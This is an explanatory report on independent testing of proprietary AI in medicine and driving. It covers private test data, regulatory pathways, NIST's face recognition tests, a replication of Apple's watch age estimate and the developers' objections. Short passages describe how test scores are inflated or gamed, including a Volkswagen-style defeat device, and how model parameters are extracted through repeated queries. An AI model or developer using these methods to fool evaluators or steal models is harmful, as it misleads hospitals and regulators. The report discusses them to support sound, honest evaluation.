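# Independent evaluation of proprietary AI on private data in medicine and self-driving

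## Who tests what, and on whose data

An independent evaluation of an AI system is a test by someone who neither built the system nor gains from its sale. This report covers systems that read medical scans, estimate a patient's risk of illness or drive cars. The companies that build them usually keep the model, the code and the training data secret, so a hospital or road authority that wants to know how well a product works has to start from the company's own figures. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 US authorizations of AI-enabled medical devices up to June 2026. Three-quarters were in radiology, and 335 of the total were granted in 2025.

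A company's own tests have some value, because it knows the product best and has the most material to test it with. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that took public comments on how to hold AI systems to account, judged internal testing to be the more mature practice for now. But it concluded in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because a firm may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

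### Two meanings of "private data"

People on both sides of the argument talk about testing on "private data", and they can mean nearly opposite things.

One kind of private data is the scans, patient records or driving logs that a developer holds but does not share, and uses to support its published claims. Suppose a company licenses 50,000 chest scans, trains its system on 45,000 and reports its accuracy on the other 5,000. An outsider cannot tell whether the 5,000 were easy cases, whether scans of the same patient were in both sets, or whether the people who labelled the scans made mistakes.

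The other kind of private data is held-back test data, which a hospital, public agency or evaluator owns and the developer has never seen. Secrecy makes this kind of test stronger because the developer cannot have trained its system on the cases or adjusted it until it did well on them.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of private test for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers build internal tests, which they regard as a competitive advantage and do not always share. Firms that build products on those models have tests made from their users' data, which they withhold for privacy. *TRUCE* proposes another kind of private test, whose owner never shows the questions to the model's developer.

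If a hospital sells its scan archive to a developer for training, those scans are no longer held back from that developer and can't be used to test its models. The hospital can still use them to test models from a competitor that never bought them.

### What each party wants to keep secret

A test involves three possible secrets: the model, the test cases and the results.

Developers want to protect the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) discusses why, focusing on large general-purpose models. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, cost tens of millions of dollars to produce for the most advanced commercial systems. Details of design and training would help a rival, and the training data may contain personal information or invite copyright claims. A model that reads mammograms probably costs far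 less to train, but its developer still has reason to worry about rivals. Developers may also prefer to be vague about which version is being tested. An evaluator needs to know, because a company could otherwise submit one version and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which is fairly easy to do and need not reveal anything else about the version.

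The evaluator wants to keep the test cases secret so that nobody can train on them. When the test cases are patient records, the hospital also has a duty to keep them confidential. Developers have their own test cases to protect, as Rajore and colleagues describe.

Companies often don't publish the results of their internal tests. BSA, a software industry group, told the NTIA that a duty to publish would lead firms to examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. Hospitals choosing between products, however, have an interest in seeing the results, and academic evaluators usually want to publish them.

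These wishes conflict because someone has to run the model on the cases. The developer can record any scans the hospital sends to its server, and the hospital holds a copy of the software if the developer installs it there. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private before it can run the test or agree to it. A trusted third party can host both the model and the cases. Engineers have also built technical substitutes for a third party, such as secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected parts of a computer that even its operator cannot read. Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals protect the developer's secrets but neglect the evaluator's.

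### Sensitivity, specificity and external validation

Suppose a company builds a system that looks for a disease on scans and tests it on 1,000 people from the hospitals that supplied its training data. An outside evaluator then tests the same finished system on 1,000 people from a hospital that supplied none.

| | Company's own test | Outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
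| Of these, the system flags | 90 | 78 |
| People without the disease | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, the system leaves unflagged | 855 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 78% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 88.8% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, 90 out of 100 in the company's test. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, 855 out of 900. The remaining 45 are false positives. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 people whom the system classifies correctly. It can mislead when a disease is uncommon. In this example, a system that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate but would find no cases.

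Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. Many systems compute a score for each scan and flag those above a threshold, so a developer can lower the threshold to catch more disease, but this also causes more false alarms. Bucknall and colleagues point out that if the developer knows an evaluator will judge sensitivity alone, it can raise sensitivity while making the other measures worse.

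The right-hand column shows an external validation, a test of a finished model on data from a source not used to build it. In the company's test the system flags 135 people, and two-thirds of them have the disease. At the outside hospital it flags 168, and fewer than half do.

In published research, AI is often less accurate on data from a new centre. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of AI that recognises the standard views in a pregnancy scan. Only 27 reported a test on data from a centre that had contributed nothing to training. Accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points, with the middle half of the falls between 3.1 and 11.8 points. Only 12 of the 78 studies covered a device with regulatory clearance or a European mark, so the figures are a better guide to research models than to products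 on sale.

An external validation is not always independent, because a company can buy data from a new hospital and run the test itself. It can also test at four hospitals and report only the two best results.

### Why a test set loses value once the developer has seen it

If a developer trains a model on a test's cases, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Even without training on those cases, the developer can inflate the score by using the same test many times.

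If a system's true accuracy is 90%, its score on a test of 500 cases will vary with the cases drawn. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. If a developer tests 20 versions on the same 500 cases, all with a true accuracy of 90% and making their errors independently, the highest score will be on average about 1.87 standard errors, or 2.5 points, above the true value. A developer that reports only the best score will therefore report, on average, about 92.5% for a system that is no better than the other 19, even without cheating. On 500 fresh cases, that system's expected score would be 90% again.

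Assuming independent errors overstates the expected gain, because versions of one system tend to fail on the same hard cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between the versions' scores, the gain falls to about 1.8 points. A larger test also reduces it, to 0.8 points with 5,000 cases and independent errors. But a developer that studies the mistakes and adjusts the system after each round can gain more than one that only picks the best-scoring version. A two-point gain from luck would be enough to rank the worse of two close competitors first.

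Test cases also leak by accident. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey of papers testing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. In 42% of the papers, the researchers may have given OpenAI their test items, because they used interfaces whose terms did not rule out reuse for training. The survey put the total at 4.7 million items from 263 tests. A hospital that sends scans to a developer's cloud service runs a similar risk unless the contract forbids reuse and somebody can check that the developer complies. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, were concerned enough about this risk to run OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and withhold their fully hidden questions.

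A company that knows how a test is run can game it, even without seeing the test cases. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in certain cars used the steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether an official test was under way. Outside the test, the software made the emission controls perform worse. They add that an AI developer would not need such detection software, because it usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout.

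### How medical AI reaches the market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, through three main routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the company must present evidence of safety and effectiveness. A low-to-moderate-risk device with no predecessor can take the De Novo route. The third route is the 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA calls a successful 510(k) a "clearance" and reserves "approval" for the first route.

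Of the 1,614 medical AI authorizations that Alshahrani counted, 1,553 (96.2%) came through the 510(k) route. A De Novo device can serve as the predecessor for later 510(k) devices. Of the 40 De Novo grants on the list, 22 opened categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 devices by 510(k). People disagree about whether the 510(k) standard, similarity to an older product, is good enough.

The company runs the tests or pays someone else to run them. The FDA reviews the results but does not test products itself. A 510(k) application must describe the tests and their results, but most do not need clinical data, according to the FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*. Outsiders see much less than the agency does. The usual public document is a summary that the company writes and the FDA posts online 30 days after its decision. It cannot contain raw data, trade secrets or anything that identifies a patient.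 Instead of providing a summary, the company can promise to send its safety and effectiveness information, with trade secrets and patient details removed, to anyone who asks in writing.

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,105 of these summaries, for devices that the FDA cleared between 2021 and 2025. They excluded 586 that contained no evidence on any of their criteria. Of the remaining 519, 33.5% showed validation across several sites, patient groups, machines or external datasets. That is about 16% of all 1,105, so the 33.5% figure may overstate how common such validation is. Salih and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have done such tests and left them out of its summary.

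*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reviewed devices authorized up to June 2024. It found prospective testing, which follows patients forward from the start of a study, for 33 (5%) of the 717 radiology devices that had documents to examine. For 56 (8%), the testing included a human working with the system. A later census gives its result in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

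In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark. The manufacturer assembles the technical file and clinical evidence, then declares that the device complies with the law. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body (a certification organisation designated by a national authority) first audits the manufacturer and reviews the file. It mostly examines the company's evidence and does not normally run the software on its own patient cases. For most AI software, neither the file nor the notified body's assessment is public.

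### How self-driving cars reach the road

US carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards, but its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that the agency does not approve or certify any vehicle before sale. The manufacturer must use "reasonable care" in declaring that the vehicle complies. SEMA, a trade association for makers of car parts, tells its members that they may rely on engineering analysis, physical tests or computer simulation, and that crash tests are not required. The company gives NHTSA the results only if the agency asks for them.

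NHTSA can run compliance tests itself on vehicles already on the market. In a notice of interpretation, it said that its official test procedures govern only its own checks. A company may therefore certify a vehicle of novel design even if the agency cannot test it by those procedures, which reverses what NHTSA told Google in 2016. For automated driving, the agency has voluntary guidance. According to a meeting record at GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, NHTSA began revising this guidance in July 2026, and comments stay open until July 2027.

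Europe and many other markets use type approval, under which a public authority must accept a vehicle type before the company can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, divides the evidence by how confidential it is. The manufacturer gives the authority a short description of the system and a formal package on its design and safety. More sensitive analysis stays on the company's premises, where inspectors can read it. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, then verifies the documents with spot checks and its own tests, but does not repeat all of the company's testing. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety.

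The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, carried out a type approval of this general kind for Tesla's FSD Supervised, a driver-assistance system that needs a human to watch the road. The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 of the agency's own test runs, alongside data from Tesla whose collection process the agency checked. That is far more outside testing than the FDA does for a 510(k) device. The RDW did not publish the evidence, though, and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked in its *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* whether the RDW could release the data behind its conclusion that the system improves road safety.

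In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human, and report on its performance after launch. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafting group's co-chair explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, than on strict tests with pass marks. The manufacturer therefore still produces most of the evidence, and the authority mainly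 judges whether it is credible.

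## The case for requiring outside tests on data the developer has not seen

Supporters of outside testing argue that nobody should rely on a company's accuracy figure until an outsider has had a fair chance to prove it wrong. *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them* (Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for medicine, using "data hugging" to mean refusing to share the data behind a claim. It cites a review of 1,342 studies of AI in critical care, of which 85% did not share their data and 87% did not share their code. Its main example is Apple's claim that it can estimate a person's age from a watch to within about three years.

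### Apple's claim

An Apple Watch shines green light into the wrist to measure how blood volume changes with each heartbeat, a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). Arteries stiffen with age, which alters the shape of the pulse, so a model can learn to estimate age from it. Researchers hope that an estimate higher than the wearer's actual age is a sign of disease. Miller, Futoma and colleagues reported such a link in a study of 213,593 people, *A wearable-based aging clock associates with disease and behavior* (2025).

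The original age estimates came from *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023), by Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, who all worked at Apple. They used recordings from 141,207 participants in the Apple Heart and Movement Study, which Apple sponsors. On average, the estimates were 3.19 years too high or too low. The researchers tested the age predictor on participants they had not used to fit it, but all participants came from the same study and wore the same brand of watch, so this was not an external validation. A later version had an error of about 2.4 years in people who reported being healthy and about 3.2 years in participants overall.

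Karpurapu and colleagues found these numbers hard to believe. Other groups had reported errors of seven to ten years, and even estimates from chemical marks on DNA are off by about 3.6 years. Outsiders could not check them because Apple had not released its model. Apple could not release the recordings either, because the consent form participants signed does not allow it to share sensor data, according to Abbaspourazad and colleagues.

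Karpurapu and colleagues hoped that checking the age estimates would help them judge whether to trust the watch's results on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Detecting atrial fibrillation matters more than estimating age, but its reported accuracy is harder to check. Atrial fibrillation is easy to detect in clean recordings, so a company can report near-perfect accuracy by leaving out the noisy ones, and outsiders don't know what Apple left out. Age, unlike atrial fibrillation, does not come and go, and public datasets record it.

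This step in their argument is weak. They call the two "totally different problems", and Apple gave the FDA extensive results on atrial fibrillation. A mistake in the age figure would be a reason to look harder at how Apple tests its models, but it would not show that the heartbeat detector fails.

### The attempt to replicate it

Karpurapu and colleagues studied finger recordings from 170,624 people in UK Biobank, a British health database open to approved researchers. They began with a known measure of ageing, the arterial stiffness index, which is a person's height divided by the time between the two peaks of the pulse wave. The median index rises from about 7.3 metres per second at age 40 to nearly 9.9 at age 70, but people of the same age differ widely. A quarter of 40-year-olds have an index above 8.8, which is higher than the median for 50-year-olds. The researchers then trained two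 deep-learning models of their own on the recordings, a standard design called ResNet and a smaller one called SMoLK, which three of the four had helped to develop.

| Method | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Guessing the average age for everyone | 6.98 |
| Arterial stiffness index, straight-line fit | 6.85 |
| Arterial stiffness index, curved fit | 6.78 |
| SMoLK | 5.97 |
| ResNet | 5.24 |

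They describe these results as close to random guessing, which slightly understates ResNet's performance. ResNet cut the error by a quarter, but its error was still two years larger than that of Apple's model.

The authors list several differences between their test and Apple's. They used finger recordings while Apple used wrist recordings, which should have helped them because a finger usually gives a cleaner signal. They also allow that another model design or more tuning might have done better, but they do not believe such differences explain the gap.

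The studies also differ in age range, since UK Biobank participants were roughly 40 to 70 and Apple's study took adults of any age. If ages are spread evenly between 40 and 70, guessing 55 every time gives an average error of 7.5 years. If they are spread evenly from 18 to 80, guessing the midpoint, 49, gives an average error of 15.5 years. The narrow range therefore makes any model look closer to guesswork. *Physiological Waveform Features Based Aging Clocks Associate with Cardiovascular Disease* (Pal, Barney and Cannesson, 2026) reports an average error of 5.90 years with pulse recordings from surgical patients, slightly worse than ResNet's. But those patients were aged 18 to 90, and the published figures imply that guessing the average age would have been wrong by around 14 years, so pulse signals clearly contain a good deal of information about age. The wider range doesn't explain Apple's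 three-year error, and if anything makes it more surprising.

The most serious difference is the amount of data recorded from each person. UK Biobank supplied a single pulse per person, stored as 100 data points. Apple had an average of about 140 one-minute recordings per participant, taken on about 93 different days, and combined them before estimating age. *Smartwatch Photoplethysmography-Derived Heart Age via ECG-Guided Cross-Modal Pretraining* (2026) reports that movement, temperature, skin contact and the fit of the watch all add random error to a single recording, and it recommends pooling several. If these errors are independent, averaging 140 recordings makes them almost 12 times smaller.

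Averaging cannot remove lasting differences between people of the same age, and Karpurapu and colleagues argue that these differences set an upper limit on accuracy. But with only one pulse per person, they could not tell how much of the variation was lasting and how much would have been gone the next day. Their test is a good reason to doubt Apple's figure but cannot refute it.

Evidence from other devices is mixed. *BCG-FM* (Kjaer, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported an error of 3.26 years using a bed sensor that records the body's slight recoil at each heartbeat. The study had about six whole nights per person, so its result fits the idea that long recordings help. However, the researchers worked for Eight Sleep, which sells the sensor, and used its private customer data, so their figure is as hard to check as Apple's.

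Researchers with much less data did worse. *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (2026) gives errors of 8 to 10 years for freely available models on 906 patients under anaesthesia. In *Vascular age estimation using a consumer wearable sleep tracker*, a study of 160 healthy adults, the error was 7.25 years with an Oura smart ring and 6.28 years with a fingertip sensor.

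Apple's figure is probably more plausible than its critics allow, but a direct test would be far more informative than this kind of reasoning, and it would not have to be large. If the errors follow a bell curve, running Apple's model on 400 new volunteers would estimate its average error with a standard error of 0.1 to 0.2 years, easily precise enough to distinguish 3.2 years from 5.2. The volunteers would have to wear Apple Watches for some weeks, because the model is designed for that sensor's signal. The test would not need Apple's old recordings, which the consent form restricts. The strongest argument for outside testing is that an evaluator with the model and a few hundred new people could settle a question that researchers cannot settle without the model.

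### A standing public test

Karpurapu and colleagues want governments and funders to pay for a few large public datasets and for independent platforms that evaluate models. They would start with common, deadly diseases, such as heart rhythm problems and breast cancer, that doctors can catch early from data clinics or devices already collect. Academics could use the public datasets to build their own models, but the platforms would need cases withheld from developers to test commercial products.

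Their precedent for the platform is the face recognition vendor test run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST has since split the test into two programmes, one for identifying people and one for analysing images of faces, but the procedures are the same.

Entry is free and open to developers worldwide, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, the instructions for one of the tests. The developer adapts its software to NIST's published interface, runs it on sample images, then encrypts it and sends it to NIST. The software is already compiled, so NIST can run it without the source code. NIST repeats the sample run to check that its copy gives the same answers as the developer's, then runs the full test on its own computers.

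NIST keeps the photographs it uses to test face recognition software in-house. The main collection for a 2019 report contained 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, and developers could not access it. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes further precautions. NIST provides no training images, and the software may not adapt to the pictures it processes or contact a server. If NIST catches a developer's software trying to contact one, it stops all of that developer's tests and deletes that developer's reports.

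Developers can submit only once every four months, partly to limit how closely they can tune their software to the test. At that rate, a company would need more than six years to test 20 versions and advertise the one that happened to score highest.

The agreement that developers sign also protects their secrets. In NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), the agency promises to treat the software as confidential business information, use it only for the test and share it with no one else without written permission. In return, the developer must let NIST publish all the results under the company's name, and NIST does not accept anonymous entries. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives the software, so it can't see its score before deciding whether to take part.

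NIST's published reports give the algorithms' speed, memory use, and error rates for different population groups and types of image, but they do not explain how the algorithms work. In 2019 NIST compared error rates between demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images. No company could have made that comparison alone, because none has its competitors' software.

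Companies take part even though the agreement does not oblige them to, partly because they can advertise their results. In August 2026, SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* carried the French firm's announcement that it had come first in most of the scenarios tested. A company can also promote a middling score. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Entrust rose from 289th to 178th place in one category.

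NIST's facial recognition tests also show developers what their rivals can do. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), a research director at IDEMIA says the tests make everyone compete. The article partly credits them for the technology's improvement over two decades. It also quotes NIST's Patrick Grother, who calls testing on unseen images the "gold standard" because it leaves fewer opportunities to cheat.

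NIST accepts software that is not on sale, so a published score may belong to a prototype. A medical equivalent would need to give hospitals the score of the version they are buying, and the version numbers that Bucknall and colleagues suggest could help with that.

Good test cases are also harder to get in medicine. A photograph needs only a correct label, but an evaluator may have to wait years to learn whether a woman with a clear mammogram later developed cancer. Pulse models also need separate recordings for each brand of watch, because each brand has its own sensor. Karpurapu and colleagues accept that somebody would have to pay for regular updates as medical practice changes. Such testing is still feasible, since researchers in England have already run competing eye-screening products on patient images that the companies had not seen.

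Karpurapu and colleagues ask for such a test to exist, but they do not say that developers should have to enter it. To make entry mandatory, a regulator would have to make it a condition of sale, or hospitals would have to make it a condition of purchase.

### Unseen data as a substitute for regulation

In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, written testimony to a US House committee, Obermeyer (2025) recommends tests on unseen data as a way to reduce regulation. Obermeyer is a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who builds and evaluates medical AI. He told the committee that getting a product through the FDA takes months or years and costs nearly $1 million in consultants and other experts. Despite this expense, many authorized devices rely on fairly small datasets from a single site.

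Obermeyer proposes instead testing whether an AI system predicts what its maker says it predicts. The predictions are about something measurable, so an evaluator can compare them with what happened. The test data must represent the whole population, including people who live far from the big academic hospitals where most current tools are trained, and must not include people whose data was used in training. The FDA could run these tests itself or work with medical societies. Obermeyer would exempt predictive algorithms from medical device rules if they met performance and safety standards. He expects this to help small companies, because the current regulatory system favours firms that are good at dealing with government.

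He limits the proposal to predictive accuracy and says that only a randomized trial can show whether a tool improves patients' health. For example, he and his colleagues trained a model to predict sudden cardiac death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A test on unseen patients could show that the model picks out the people at highest risk, but not that fewer of them die when doctors use it to decide who gets an implanted defibrillator.

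The same project shows how hard it is to obtain data for such tests. Obermeyer needed ten years to assemble the data he wanted, and he worked with collaborators in Sweden because access there was quicker and easier than in the United States. An outside evaluator would face similar delays. Obermeyer wants federal agencies to supply health data within days.

Obermeyer also has a commercial interest, which he discloses. He co-founded Dandelion Health, which holds a very large health dataset and is working with the American Heart Association to evaluate AI for heart disease. The company would probably gain business if the FDA took his advice. Karpurapu and colleagues have an interest too, since they build pulse-reading models and would benefit from access to data on Apple's scale. These interests raise the question of who should do the testing, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

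### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator can be a separate organisation and still depend on the company it evaluates. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how much this matters, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

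Under the rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit cost around 40,000 for the textile plants that made up most of the sample. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

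Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to follow a new system for two years. The researchers assigned each of these an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats, ranging from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

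Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully when the factory had not chosen and paid them, so the difference came from the arrangement rather than from better auditors.

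The experiment can't show which change helped most, because the factories got all of them together. The researchers think the changes depend on one another. Random assignment, for example, would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. They also warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

Medical AI closely resembles the Gujarat case in one respect. A company that wants FDA clearance runs its own tests or chooses and pays whoever runs them, and European manufacturers choose and pay their notified body. Repeat checks should be easier than in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day, while a finished model usually stays the same until the developer updates it. A second evaluator could therefore run the same version on another set of unseen cases.

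Medical evaluators have more room for judgement, however. They decide which patients to include, whose diagnosis counts as correct and where to set the threshold for a positive result. An evaluator who wants to be hired again can make these choices in the developer's favour without inventing any numbers, and repeating the evaluation under the same plan will not reveal the bias. NTIA therefore considers it critical that auditors disclose the scope and method of their work. It would be safer still for a regulator or another body with no stake in the result to set the plan before anyone runs the software.

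Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year. An AI evaluator needs technical skill and cases that the developer has not seen, and for a rare disease only a few hospitals may have enough such cases. A public body like NIST avoids the problem of developers choosing and paying their own evaluators, because it charges no fee and gives every developer the same test.

More honest audits probably reduced pollution because the factories expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator recorded 4,269 actions against factories in the sample over about four years, from warning letters to orders to cut off the electricity. An independent test of an AI system might change very little if neither regulators nor hospitals acted on a bad result. Companies might also skip the test even if it were compulsory. Gujarat could close a factory for failing to submit an audit, yet around 30% of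 the factories in the experiment submitted none in a given year.

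## The developers' case for keeping control of testing

Many of the developers' objections are to the terms of outside testing more than to the idea itself. Developers worry about what an outsider would see and what would happen to the results. Their case is scattered across comments to regulators, licence terms and trade association filings, and some parts are much stronger than others.

### Copying the model

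Developers worry that outside access could help a rival copy their model, and some keep even its general design secret. Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI left GPT-4's architecture out of its technical report and gave "the competitive landscape" as a reason.

An accuracy test needs only the system's answers, not its weights or design. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) accepts that outside access can endanger trade secrets but adds that inputs and outputs may be enough for some questions, such as whether a system discriminates unlawfully. Developers can reduce the risk further by keeping the model on their own server and letting the evaluator send cases to it, although they then see the cases.

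The outputs of such a test reveal very little about a large model. Yes-or-no answers on 10,000 scans contain at most 10,000 bits of information, far too few to determine the weights of an image model with 25 million 16-bit weights, which take up 400 million bits. A competitor could train an imitation on the answers, but an evaluator already has the correct diagnoses, which would be better training data.

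Small models are much easier to copy. Many hospital risk scores are logistic regressions. The system multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a fixed weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability, p. Anyone who sees p can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here b is the constant, the x's are the measurements and the w's are their weights. Someone free to invent patients could learn b by entering zero for every measurement, then learn each weight by setting that measurement alone to 1. A score with 30 inputs would take 31 queries. If the system rounds its probabilities, the copy is only approximate. If it gives only a yes-or-no flag, the copier needs many more queries.

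Repeated queries can expose parts of large models too. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind discussed attacks that steal part of a commercial language model. He and his colleagues had recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in query fees. They used the detailed scores that OpenAI's interface gave for possible next words. OpenAI and Google later restricted those outputs.

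A developer therefore has good reason to limit the number of queries and to return no more detail than the test needs, but less reason to refuse a single run on a fixed set of cases. If it has already installed its software in customers' hospitals, an evaluator who accepts the same licence terms adds little risk. Some evaluators want to look inside the model, which allows more powerful tests, but a developer can refuse that and still agree to the single run.

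### What counts as a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The European Union adopted a similar definition in a directive the same year.

Weights, source code and training data can all qualify as trade secrets. A low accuracy score fits the definition less well. A rival might use it in a sales pitch, but much of the benefit to the developer of keeping it secret is that customers don't know about it. A customer who measures the accuracy of a product it has bought also hasn't stolen anything.

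The first condition explains why developers insist on confidentiality agreements. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide test data, the US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, but noted that an owner loses that property by disclosing the secret to people with no duty to protect it. A developer that gave its code to a university without conditions could therefore lose its protection against everyone else. It keeps the protection if the university first signs a confidentiality agreement, as NIST does for face recognition software.

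Developers also worry that the 2016 Act does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. A customer who works out a risk score's weights from its outputs may have done nothing unlawful, so developers forbid reverse engineering in their licence terms. The same terms could cover an evaluator, so trade-secret law gives developers good reason to attach conditions to a test but little reason to refuse one.

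### Evidence that only regulators see

Developers can fairly point out that they already show their evidence to a regulator, and that the law lets the regulator keep it private. The US Freedom of Information Act allows anyone to request records from a federal agency, but its Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information it obtained from others.

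From 1974, courts generally treated such information as confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to collect similar information. The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The court ruled that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and supplies it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

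Unpublished test results for a medical AI product will often meet that standard. Since 2016, an agency has generally also needed to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects before it can withhold a record. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about a drug maker's records, a federal appeals court took this to mean harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, and it upheld the FDA's redactions.

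Confidentiality helps regulators because a company will hand over more, with less argument, if its competitors cannot request the file. But the quality of the evidence limits what a confidential review can establish, and the FDA relies on tests that the company ran or paid for. Medical Device Network reports that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past records or fixed sets of cases, and that the FDA has asked for advice on measuring how devices perform in actual use.

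A file that only the FDA has read cannot help a hospital choose between two cleared products. Hospitals and journalists would have a better claim to results that the agency produced itself, since Exemption 4 covers information obtained from someone else. If the FDA ran tests on unseen patients, as Obermeyer proposes, it would have a harder time keeping the scores from the public, although it could still withhold any company secrets in the report.

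### Test records in lawsuits

Under US court rules, each side in a civil case can demand documents relevant to the dispute, within limits of cost and legal privilege. Suppose a company advertises a sensitivity of 90% and an outside hospital measures 78%. A patient whose cancer the system missed could obtain the hospital's report and argue that the company knew of the problem and failed to warn anyone. Without the report, the company could say it had no reason to doubt its own figure.

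This is probably a real deterrent, but it applies just as much to the company's internal tests, which a court can also order it to produce. The same reasoning would therefore count against any testing at all. Ignorance is also a limited defence, because US courts generally expect a manufacturer to know its product as an expert would, including what reasonable testing would have revealed. A good outside result can help the company in court, and a judge can stop the other side from passing trade secrets to competitors.

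Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a campaign by Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, for states to set up voluntary panels of outside testers and give companies some legal protection for taking part. A California bill to do this, SB 813, stalled in 2025. Fathom planned to bring back a revised version in 2026 with a different type of protection.

Such a bargain would address the developers' worry directly, but it might disadvantage injured people. If a panel's approval weakened a patient's claim, a lenient panel could leave that patient worse off than no panel would. A narrower rule could stop lawyers from using a company's agreement to a test as evidence against it, while still letting them use the results.

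### Testing the wrong use or the wrong version

The FDA clears a medical device for stated uses, which may specify the type of scanner, the patients' ages and the condition. An outside evaluator's data may not match those uses. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 90% on the scanners it supports and 70% on others. If 30% of the diseased patients in a test came from unsupported scanners, the overall sensitivity would be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70%, or 84%. The developer could fairly object that this understates how well its product works when hospitals follow the instructions. Apple could object similarly to the attempt to check its age estimates with finger recordings.

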